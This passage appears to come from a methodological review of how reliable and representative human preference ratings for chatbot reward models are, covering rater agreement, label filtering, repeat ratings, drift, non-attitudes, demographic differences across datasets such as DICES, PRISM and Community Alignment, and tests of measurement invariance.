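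Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided that problem by giving both tasks to the same 33 graduate students at different times. In one task, the students scored replies from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the reply they preferred or said they had no preference. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs, which came from Anthropic's data.

Two students agreed on 59% of pairs when they chose between the replies and on 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from scores. The difference almost disappears after correcting for chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for scores. The students reached opposite verdicts slightly more often when they chose (19% of pairs compared with 14%), because more of the disagreements with scores involved a tie for one student. So this study gives little reason to think choices are more reliable than scores.

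The students' choices matched their own scores on only 60% of pairs, hardly more often than they matched another student's choices. The gap is wider after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.50 for their own scores and 0.40 for another student's choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks measure different things. This is possible, but people also contradict themselves when they repeat the same task, and the students did each task only once.

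Only about a quarter of the pairs with the largest disagreements in one task also had large disagreements in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as evidence that few pairs are inherently ambiguous, but the evidence is weak because each pair had only two raters. Even if people in general split evenly between two replies, two raters will agree half the time, so a pair may look disputed in one task and not in the other by chance.

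In HelpSteer2-Preference, scores and choices matched much more closely. Raters scored both replies and then immediately said which was better and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, compared with 0.55 between the students' choices and scores. One reason is that Wang and colleagues combined several raters' labels and removed outliers, which reduces random error. Another is probably that people try to be consistent with a score they have just given.

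The choices still added some detail, because raters preferred one reply overall in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting from the same language model and using the same replies. The best model trained on scores got 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best trained on choices got 92.7%. With about 3,000 test pairs, a difference this small could easily be chance. Without information about how strong each preference was, the model trained on choices got 91.5%. Training first on scores and then on choices gave 93.7%, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks. These results can exceed the ceiling for rater data because many of RewardBench's pairs have a clear answer, such as correct code paired with incorrect code.

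Whether people score replies or choose between them can also affect which chatbot appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, and used each to select the best of 64 replies from Alpaca. They then measured how often people judged the selected reply better than one from a stronger OpenAI model. When people chose between the replies, the choice-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the choice-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the score-trained one by 5. A developer who collects choices for both training and testing could therefore overestimate the advantage of training on choices.

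### Agreement after removing the disagreement

Some datasets have much higher published agreement than any in the table above. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, which they take as a sign of good reliability, but the raw labels had a kappa of 0.489.

They first kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, usually because raters had disagreed about which reply was better.

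Keeping only the three most similar labels raises agreement even if the labels are random. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between two replies. At least three of them must get the same result, so the three labels that are kept always agree perfectly. The effect was weaker in HelpSteer2-Preference, which used six levels of preference and sometimes had only three raters, but it still raised agreement.

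The kappa for the original HelpSteer2 ratings is also higher after filtering, at 0.791 compared with the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues found with all the labels included. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the kappa of their students' choices from 0.43 to 0.72 by dropping the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. (The 0.43 includes the strength of each preference, unlike the 0.40 in the table.) In each case, the higher figure measures agreement only on the labels that remain, not how well the raters agreed overall.

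Filtering may still improve training data if it mostly removes careless work. But like a model of each rater's reliability, it can treat a minority taste as carelessness. In OpenAI's summarization project, leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not help the reward model. Labels that raters were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

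## Studies in which the same people rate again

When two raters disagree, their labels don't show whether either would give the same answer next week. To find out, researchers have to have the same person rate the same reply again.

Labels can change over time for several reasons. A rater may be inconsistent at random, choosing one reply today and the other next week. A rater may also *drift*, applying a standard that moves in one direction. Labels can also change because the developer hires new raters or rewrites the instructions, even if each existing rater stays the same.

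Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, each with a short and a long reply, and picks the long one in 50. A month later she judges the same pairs again. If she switches to the long reply in 15 pairs and away from it in 15 others, she has repeated 70% of her choices and still picks the long reply in 50 pairs. This is random inconsistency, which averages out over many labels. If she switches to the long reply in 25 pairs and away from it in only 5, she has also repeated 70% of her choices but now picks the long reply in 70 pairs. This is drift, and a reward model trained on the later labels would learn to favor length.

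Test-retest consistency is the same in both cases, so researchers can't use it to detect drift unless they also report the direction of the changes. The labels would have shifted in the same way if the developer had replaced the rater with someone who likes long replies. Researchers can distinguish drift from a change of raters only by having the same people rate again under the same instructions.

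### The same choice three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat-rating test. The researchers collected questions that 87 people had asked ChatGPT. A language model answered each question twice, once with access to personal facts about the user and once without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive and said whether it was much better or slightly better. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

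When raters repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points, and the actual margin is wider because only ten people made them. A gap of this size could easily be chance, although strong preferences should be more stable than weak ones.

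The 68% still gives a rough idea of how noisy a single choice is. If people pick the reply they usually prefer with the same probability each time, that probability must be about 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About a fifth of labels would then contradict the rater's usual preference. That estimate is probably too high, because participants could also call the replies about the same, so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie.

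InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, slightly more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. The tasks were too different for this comparison to show that disagreement between raters is all random inconsistency. Participants in the memory study judged only answers to their own questions, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with each other about the same pair.

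The researchers trained and tested a reward model on the 291 choices in which participants had called one reply much better. It predicted 72.8% of them, close to the 74% rate at which people had repeated such choices. With that repeat rate, the highest accuracy the model could reach is between 74% and 85%, so it could still improve.

The published counts don't separate switches toward the personalized reply from switches away from it, so they can't show whether anyone drifted.

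### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. This suggested that many of them had no opinion on the issue but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results substantially.

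Other people care about the question but haven't settled on an answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. These *constructed preferences* can depend on wording. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. They may also choose one option over another but then score the rejected option higher.

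Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied these ideas to chatbot ratings. They looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored several chatbots' replies to messages they had written, and sorted 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | What the rater lacks | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Any real preference | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
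| Constructed preference | A fixed way of weighing the reply's qualities | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Attention, or a clear understanding of the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A settled view on something they care about | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

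Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each category differently. They would drop non-attitudes, which contain nothing to learn, and fix the instructions or screen the raters when artifacts appear. They would keep genuine preferences, even where people disagree. Constructed preferences are harder. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A and may be worth learning. But if the choice depends on which reply comes first, a reward model shouldn't learn it.

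### How the 44 cases were found

Ghafouri and colleagues began with 683 pairs of similar messages in PRISM. In each pair, the same person had scored the replies to both messages. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. But similar messages can get different replies, which a good rater should score differently, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies. Of those, the researchers kept the 44 in which the same model had written both replies.

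The 57% is therefore a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, these cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. Estimating that, even for repeat ratings alone, would require knowing how many identical replies got similar scores, which the published counts don't include. The 44 cases also aren't independent. The three scores for "Hello" make three pairs, each at least 40 points apart, so one greeting probably accounts for three of the 25 non-attitudes.

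Ghafouri and colleagues describe the cases as judgments on different occasions, but some may not be. Several of the messages come from the middle of a conversation. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for its advice, and the reply mentions the investment tips it has just given. People rarely have the same conversation twice and get the same reply at the same point. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two replies from one model side by side, so the scores of 100 and 50 may belong to duplicates on the same screen. Scoring identical text so differently would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that an opinion had changed.

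Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. Some raters may have used it to mean "no opinion".

The classification depended on the researchers' own view of what people can have preferences about. They could think of no reason for scores of a polite greeting to range from 10 to 100, so they called this a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic messages in that category, and none of the 18 that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as support for the categories, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to them. They also acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

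A higher estimate of inconsistency is that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs. It seems to come from a larger pool of 43,933 pairs matched only on the user's message, where the scores differed by at least 15 points in 55% of pairs. Several chatbots answered each opening message in PRISM, so many of these pairs must contain different replies to the same message, and raters should score those differently.

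### The same request in different words

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no chatbot replies or repeated items, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. Within a pair, the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 cases (36%).

That figure also overstates the inconsistency. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its students. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful more than 15 points above the other.

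The remaining three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
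| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about as inconsistent on the app as on the reactor. For the app, some people scored the first wording higher and others the second, so the averages were almost the same. For the reactor, scores tended to fall with the second wording, which lowered the average by 15 points, and more raters wouldn't remove that gap.

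One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, and may not have been careless in doing so. One prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An engineer might consider these the same request, but to a layperson the second could sound more like running a power station efficiently.

### Are consistent raters harsher?

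Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm, and that excluding them reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If so, their inconsistency would not be just random noise. But both results concern how harmful prompts are, not how helpful replies are, and neither comes from repeat ratings.

The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then compared this with sets of the same size drawn at random from all of that person's scores:

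inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme ÷ expected variance of a random set

They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose Ruth and Sam both give harmless questions a 0. Ruth rates three increasingly serious privacy prompts 100 each, while Sam rates them 60, 80 and 100. Ruth's ratio for privacy is 0 and Sam's is higher, although neither has contradicted themselves and Sam has arguably made finer distinctions.

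This could explain at least part of the link with harshness. The half of raters with the lower ratios scored harm 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. People who give most harmful prompts the maximum score, as Ruth does, have high averages and little room to vary within a theme. Dividing by each person's own variation corrects for raters who give everything a similar score, but not for Ruth, because her zeros for harmless questions keep her overall variation high.

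Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from raters' age, politics and other traits, with little success. In that model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance, and differences between raters for only 11%. One would expect this if the ratio mainly reflected how varied the prompts in each theme were.

To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts.

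Some changes would also occur by chance, especially on prompts with average scores close to 50. Dividing the raters into random halves would have shown how many to expect, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Their practical advice is more convincing than these figures. They suggest repeating at least 5% of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would catch people who answer at random, but they couldn't rank the other raters reliably, because the margin of error is about 20 points for someone who gives the same answer on 70% of 20 repeated items.

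Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the check would also miss raters who consistently apply an unusual definition. The psychiatrist who gave 332 of 360 replies a 2 for boundaries would probably have passed it easily.

### Would a more concrete question help?

If people build preferences from whatever comes to mind, they should answer narrower questions more consistently, because fewer considerations are relevant. For example, a change of mood is less likely to affect whether someone thinks a reply contains a false date than whether they think it is helpful.

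A single rating question can combine several judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot replies on a five-point scale. In a second round, the raters scored similarity of meaning and of form separately. Overall similarity depended mostly on meaning (a correlation of 0.71 after controlling for form), but also on form (0.33 after controlling for meaning). A rater who paid more attention to form on another day could therefore give the same pair a different overall score. Comparing the two rounds doesn't show how often this happens, because the raters answered different questions in each.

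Trained clinicians can be very consistent over much longer periods. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed 315 practitioners who used a scale to rate how well young people function at home, at school and elsewhere. The average correlation between their total scores and reference scores was 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years, when data were available for 193 of the practitioners.

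Correlations for self-harm and substance use, which are fairly concrete, were 0.97 or above, while those for mood ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. This fits the idea that concrete questions help, though the lowest correlation, 0.885, was for behavior. The clinicians had also received training and periodic tests, and their cases may have differed far more than two competent chatbot replies do. None of these studies tested the idea directly by asking the same people a broad and a narrow question about the same replies, then repeating both questions later.

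High correlations also don't rule out drift. If a clinician began to score every case 10 points higher, the correlation with the reference scores would stay the same.

### Measuring drift in severity

To detect that kind of change, researchers have to estimate each rater's severity at different times. The basic Rasch model gives every rater a single, fixed severity. *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes a version that allows it to fluctuate at random, which captures inconsistency but not a trend. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, links each day to the one before:

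severity today = severity yesterday + random change

The model also estimates how large these changes tend to be for each rater. Someone with a stable standard gets a value near zero.

Uto had ten people grade 134 student essays over four days, about a quarter of them each day. Each grader received the essays in a different random order, so a run of bad essays was unlikely to explain why a grader seemed strict on a given day. The model expresses severity in standard deviations of the students' ability.

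Eight of the ten raters changed in strictness by no more than 0.2 over the four days. Rater 6 became 0.46 more lenient by the third day, and Rater 4 became 0.58 stricter between the second day and the fourth. If Rater 6 had been equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4 on the first day, then on the third day, choosing between the same two scores, Rater 6 would have given it the 4 about 69% of the time.

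These shifts largely canceled out across the group. Uto's severity estimates for the ten graders average −0.29 on the first day and −0.31 on the last. The graders differed from one another by up to 1.38 on the first day, much more than most of them drifted. The model may understate large drift because it assumes that such drift is rare, although this assumption fitted the data best of the four that Uto tried.

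Uto also asked three other people to deliberately change how severely they graded, and the model detected the changes. This shows that the method can detect strong drift, but not that graders naturally drift that much.

Drift is a bigger problem when raters move in the same direction. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, found such a shift in a medical school exam. Examiners scored students' clinical skills in person, with filmed performances mixed in. Some examiners saw a given film early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, films averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late.

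The filmed performances were identical, so the change must have come from the examiners. But scores for the whole exam, most of them for live students, showed no steady decline, so it is unclear how far the effect extends beyond the films.

The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station and another in which they fell by 0.14%. Neither study could rule out that the students themselves had changed. Earlier experiments had found that examiners scored a performance lower after seeing good ones, but Yeates and colleagues found no such effect. A standard correction for drift or for the preceding item could therefore make some ratings worse.

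Raters can also become better or worse at telling items apart without becoming stricter. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) estimate this change and how much each judgment depends on the item just before it. They analyzed data from 100 people who each rated ten odors on qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity.

The raters' ability to distinguish between odors rose from 0.86 for the first odor to about 1.10 for the eighth or ninth, then fell slightly to 1.05. If an odor was one unit above the point where two adjacent scores are equally likely, a rater choosing between those scores would pick the higher one 70% of the time at 0.86 and 75% at 1.10. The first few judgments were therefore noisier, even if no rater's standard had changed. Evidence that the previous odor affected individual raters was weak.

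Adding these sequence effects improved the model only slightly, lowering a measure of prediction error by 14. Allowing odors to do unusually well or badly on particular questions and with particular raters had lowered it by about 1,500, so in these data the order of the odors mattered much less than those differences.

### Drift in preferences

Pairwise choices cancel out drift in how harshly a person rates, but not changes in what that person values. Ann gave accuracy 70% of the weight and chose an accurate reply over a warmer one. She would switch to the warmer reply if that weight fell below 60%.

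None of these studies measures such a change in preferences for chatbot replies over weeks or months. The memory study covered three days, and the drift models used scores for essays and odors. Researchers can't measure the change from common preference datasets either because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same reply twice. Repeat ratings by the original raters could have shown, for example, whether Anthropic's raters grew used to better replies, as the team suspected.

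*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes how working conditions could shift many raters' preferences. People who also moderate distressing content might still feel the strain when they rate chatbot replies. They might then favor quick, strong emotional validation, even where a more measured reply would be better.

Suppose raters choose the validating reply 50% of the time when rested and 70% when strained. If 30% of the labels come from strained raters, the validating reply wins 56% of all comparisons (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70%). This would happen even if the raters were strained at different times and independently of one another.

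So far this is an untested hypothesis. *Rater State Bias* acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with much less from preference ranking. The proposed pilot would look for the validating style in publicly available chatbots. Finding it wouldn't show that strained raters had caused it, because rested people may like validation too. A more direct test would have raters judge the same pairs before and after a period of moderation work, and compare them with raters who did other work in between.

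## Comparisons between groups of raters

Raters can be careful, agree with one another and give the same answers a month later, yet have different preferences from the chatbot's users. Suppose 90% of a rater pool prefers answers with bullet points, but only 60% of users do. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two randomly chosen users would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The rater pool would therefore look more reliable than a sample of users by the usual measures, even though it is unrepresentative.

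Hiring more people from the same pool barely helps, because the error has two parts:

expected squared error = (pool's preference − users' preference)² + sampling variance

Adding raters reduces only the sampling variance. The typical error in estimating users' preference falls from about 31 percentage points with 25 raters to 30 with 400.

### Who rated for InstructGPT and Anthropic

OpenAI hired roughly forty contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a survey from Ouyang and colleagues. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

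To get the job, candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank replies and write answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the writing. This screening, like filtering labels by agreement, can exclude people who read carefully but disagree with the researchers.

Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's replies at about the same rate as raters who had. The first group had not taken the screening test but came from the same vendors as the second, so the result is weak evidence about anyone outside that workforce.

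Anthropic recruited US workers with a good record on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others through Upwork. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that Anthropic's 2022 data came from 115 raters, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels. Bai and colleagues reported that 82% of the 115 and 68% of the 28 were white. Roughly two-thirds of the 115 had a college degree.

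Neither pool resembles the public of any country or the users of a chatbot sold worldwide. Testing whether this changed the labels requires people from different groups to judge the same replies.

### DICES

For the smaller part of *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the US judge the safety of the same 350 conversations. In each, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot from the LaMDA project into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. For each conversation, they answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a rater who answered yes to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

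In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. The researchers chose the example because it was striking, and the groups were so small that the margin of error on the 34-point gap is about 27 points.

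To look for wider patterns, the researchers combined these ratings with others that raters in the US and India gave to 990 conversations. Their statistical model gives every rater and every conversation a separate baseline, then estimates how ratings vary with the rater's race, gender, age and education. The conversation baselines keep a group from looking strict merely because it judged worse conversations.

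Without demographics, differences between conversations accounted for about 32% of the variation and differences between raters for about 28%. The other 40% includes inattention and individual reactions to particular conversations. These shares come from converting the published spreads into variances.

It is hard to tell how much of the 28% lies between demographic groups. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised the share of variance explained only from 58.8% to 60.4%, but this is weak evidence about groups, because a rater's own baseline already includes whatever that rater shares with others in the same group. A better test is to compare raters within a group to raters in general, and those within a group differ almost as much. The standard deviation between raters was 0.85 without demographics and 0.81 to 0.90 with them, depending on the model. This comparison is also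 imperfect, because 44 raters had not given their race and the demographic models seem to have left them out.

The differences between groups suggest a larger role for demographics. Weighting the model's estimates by the number of raters in each group gives a variance of roughly 0.4 between groups and 0.8 between people in the same group, so groups would account for about a third of the variance between raters. That is probably too high, because chance exaggerates differences between small groups. Much of the variance between groups also comes from South Asian raters, and the model had no term for country, so part of their difference from other groups may reflect differences between India and the US. The two calculations are hard to reconcile, but both put most of the variation within groups.

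Some group differences remained when Homan and colleagues also controlled for how harmful experts considered a conversation. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. (The estimates and the discussion both support this, although one passage in the paper mistakenly reverses it.) East Asian women were less likely than white raters to do so, and South Asian women were more likely. Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten, reacted most to severity. Their predicted chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for white raters.

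*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler method, which divides a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. To see whether a higher ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often a random group's ratio is at least as high. The results can depend on how they measure agreement. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with one another most by Krippendorff's alpha, but white raters agreed most by the share of votes for the most popular answer.

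Having more raters in one group than another can also create an apparent gap. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared how well language models' judgments matched the ratings of different groups. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen rating per group for each item, the gaps shrank and some reversed, although instruction-tuned models still showed gaps between racial groups.

### PRISM

DICES covers only safety, and its raters judged other people's conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries held their own conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose the topics, but the researchers asked for two neutral conversations, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible"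 to "Perfect". The sample included about 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

Different groups of raters brought up different topics. For example, women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the links tested between topics and personal characteristics were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A group might therefore give a model lower scores only because its members asked harder questions.

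To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues compared model rankings using equal numbers of each type of conversation. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. These are the largest shifts, and rankings can change a lot when models have similar scores. In random samples of 100 participants, preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a model could shift several places even if regions didn't differ. The comparison also doesn't control for the exact topic of each conversation.

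People still disagreed when the topic was the same. In one cluster of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed. Fourteen people are too few to tell whether religion explained this.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between groups and how much from differences between individuals. Some of what looks like individual taste in PRISM must be inconsistency, since participants sometimes gave very different scores to identical replies.

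### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment project began with a survey that avoided the problem of different topics by drawing everyone's requests from the same set of 60. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for advice on productivity or a summary of who the Normans were, and chose between four replies to each. One was the default reply from Llama, Meta's language model. For most requests, the other three reflected opposite values or a balance between them. Some sets contrasted traditional with secular values, and others security with self-expression. These two dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey.

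Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each country but were distributed very similarly across countries. They suggest this is because the requests were everyday and nonpolitical. If so, nationality is a poor predictor of which of these replies a rater will prefer.

The main results leave out every case where someone chose the default reply, which weakens this conclusion. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other countries in between. That is a big difference, though translation could explain part of it, since the replies were originally in English.

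The differences within countries are also partly noise. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two value dimensions. After default choices were removed, a typical American had only five or six choices left to determine their position on both dimensions. Random choices would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many people could therefore look strongly traditional or secular without having a stable preference for either. Asking the same people about more requests would show how much of the spread is real.

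The dataset that followed contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid raters in the same countries. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can compare how different people judged the same replies.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used both PRISM and Community Alignment to test whether modeling individual preferences improves predictions. Their reward model gives each user a score of the form

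reward = shared preference + this user's deviation

For 200 English-language users in the Community Alignment dataset, the shared part of the fitted preferences predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing each user's deviations from the shared part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both datasets, a user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's choices no better than those of another user picked at random.

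The method can find strong individual preferences. In artificial data, a user's own preferences beat another user's by 40 points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents differently. Combining a group's labels might reveal a modest preference shared by the whole group, even if no individual had supplied enough data to reveal it.

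Ratings may not show differences between raters if the replies are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four replies to the same request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a reply with traditional values. If someone mentions a bereavement and every reply is secular, a religious rater can't express a preference for a reply about faith. This may help explain the result for PRISM, but it explains the result for Community Alignment less well, because the model there was told to write replies with diverse values.

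### Whose opinions tuned models match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined trained models rather than raters. It gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans.

Models trained only to predict text expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate politics and Protestant or Catholic beliefs. The opinions of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback shifted toward those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. One of these models gave President Biden over 99% approval, which suggests that training can turn a modest leaning into a nearly uniform answer.

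It isn't obvious why InstructGPT's contractors would move a model toward one side of US politics. They were young and well educated, which fits the shift, but only 17% of those surveyed were American.

A gap between a model's opinions and the public's may have several causes besides the raters. The model starts with the opinions in its pretraining text, where some groups have written far more than others. Developers then write example answers, tell raters what to reward and decide which topics the model should avoid. Tuning can include all of these developer choices, so comparing an untuned model with a tuned one doesn't isolate the raters' effect.

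Zhang, Milli and colleagues' results also point to causes besides the raters. In English, 21 models from different companies nearly all gave secular replies that favored self-expression, which would be very unlikely if each company's raters were the main cause. Some of the same models gave more traditional replies in Hindi, but this could be due to either different Hindi-speaking raters or different Hindi text in pretraining. Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to chatbot behavior, because models often express different values when they write freely. To isolate the effect of the raters, developers would have to train the same model under the same instructions with labels from different groups.

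### Do both groups mean the same thing by "helpful"?

Two groups may rate the same replies differently because they disagree about the replies or because they interpret the rating question differently. For example, when a student asks for help with an equation, one group might take "helpful" to mean giving the answer, and another might take it to mean teaching the method. The groups could agree about what each reply does and still rate the replies differently.

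*Measurement invariance* rules this out. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here *x* is the rating, *w* is the quality being measured, *v* is the group and F is the distribution of ratings. The equation means that once we know *w*, knowing the group doesn't help us predict the rating. For helpfulness, *w* would be how good a rater finds the reply. Two raters who find it equally good should be equally likely to call it helpful, whichever group they belong to.

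*Differential item functioning* (DIF) analysis tests one question at a time for differences between groups of raters. Raters from both groups judge whether the same replies are helpful and answer narrower questions about them, such as whether each reply is accurate, clear and complete. The analyst then compares how often the two groups say "helpful" when their other answers match.

In both cases of the invented example below, Group A calls 60% of replies helpful and Group B calls 45% of them helpful, but for different reasons in each case.

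| | Replies with high scores on the other questions | "Helpful" when those scores are high | "Helpful" when those scores are low | "Helpful" overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the replies: Group A | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Disagreement about the replies: Group B | 30% | 80% | 30% | 45% |
| Different use of the word: Group A | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Different use of the word: Group B | 60% | 65% | 15% | 45% |

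In the top two rows, Group B finds fewer replies accurate, clear and complete, but uses "helpful" just as Group A does. In the bottom two, the groups judge those qualities alike, but Group B needs something more before it calls a reply helpful. Analysts often test for this with a logistic regression:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + bM + cG + dMG

P is the probability of saying "helpful", M is the score on the other questions, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If *c* differs from zero while *d* doesn't, one group is more likely to say "helpful" at every score. If *d* differs from zero, use of the word is more strongly related to the other qualities in one group than in the other.

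The method can catch real errors. *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) applied several versions to an international survey containing a question mistranslated into Slovenian. A neural network and a method based on logistic regression flagged the question, but another type of method missed it.

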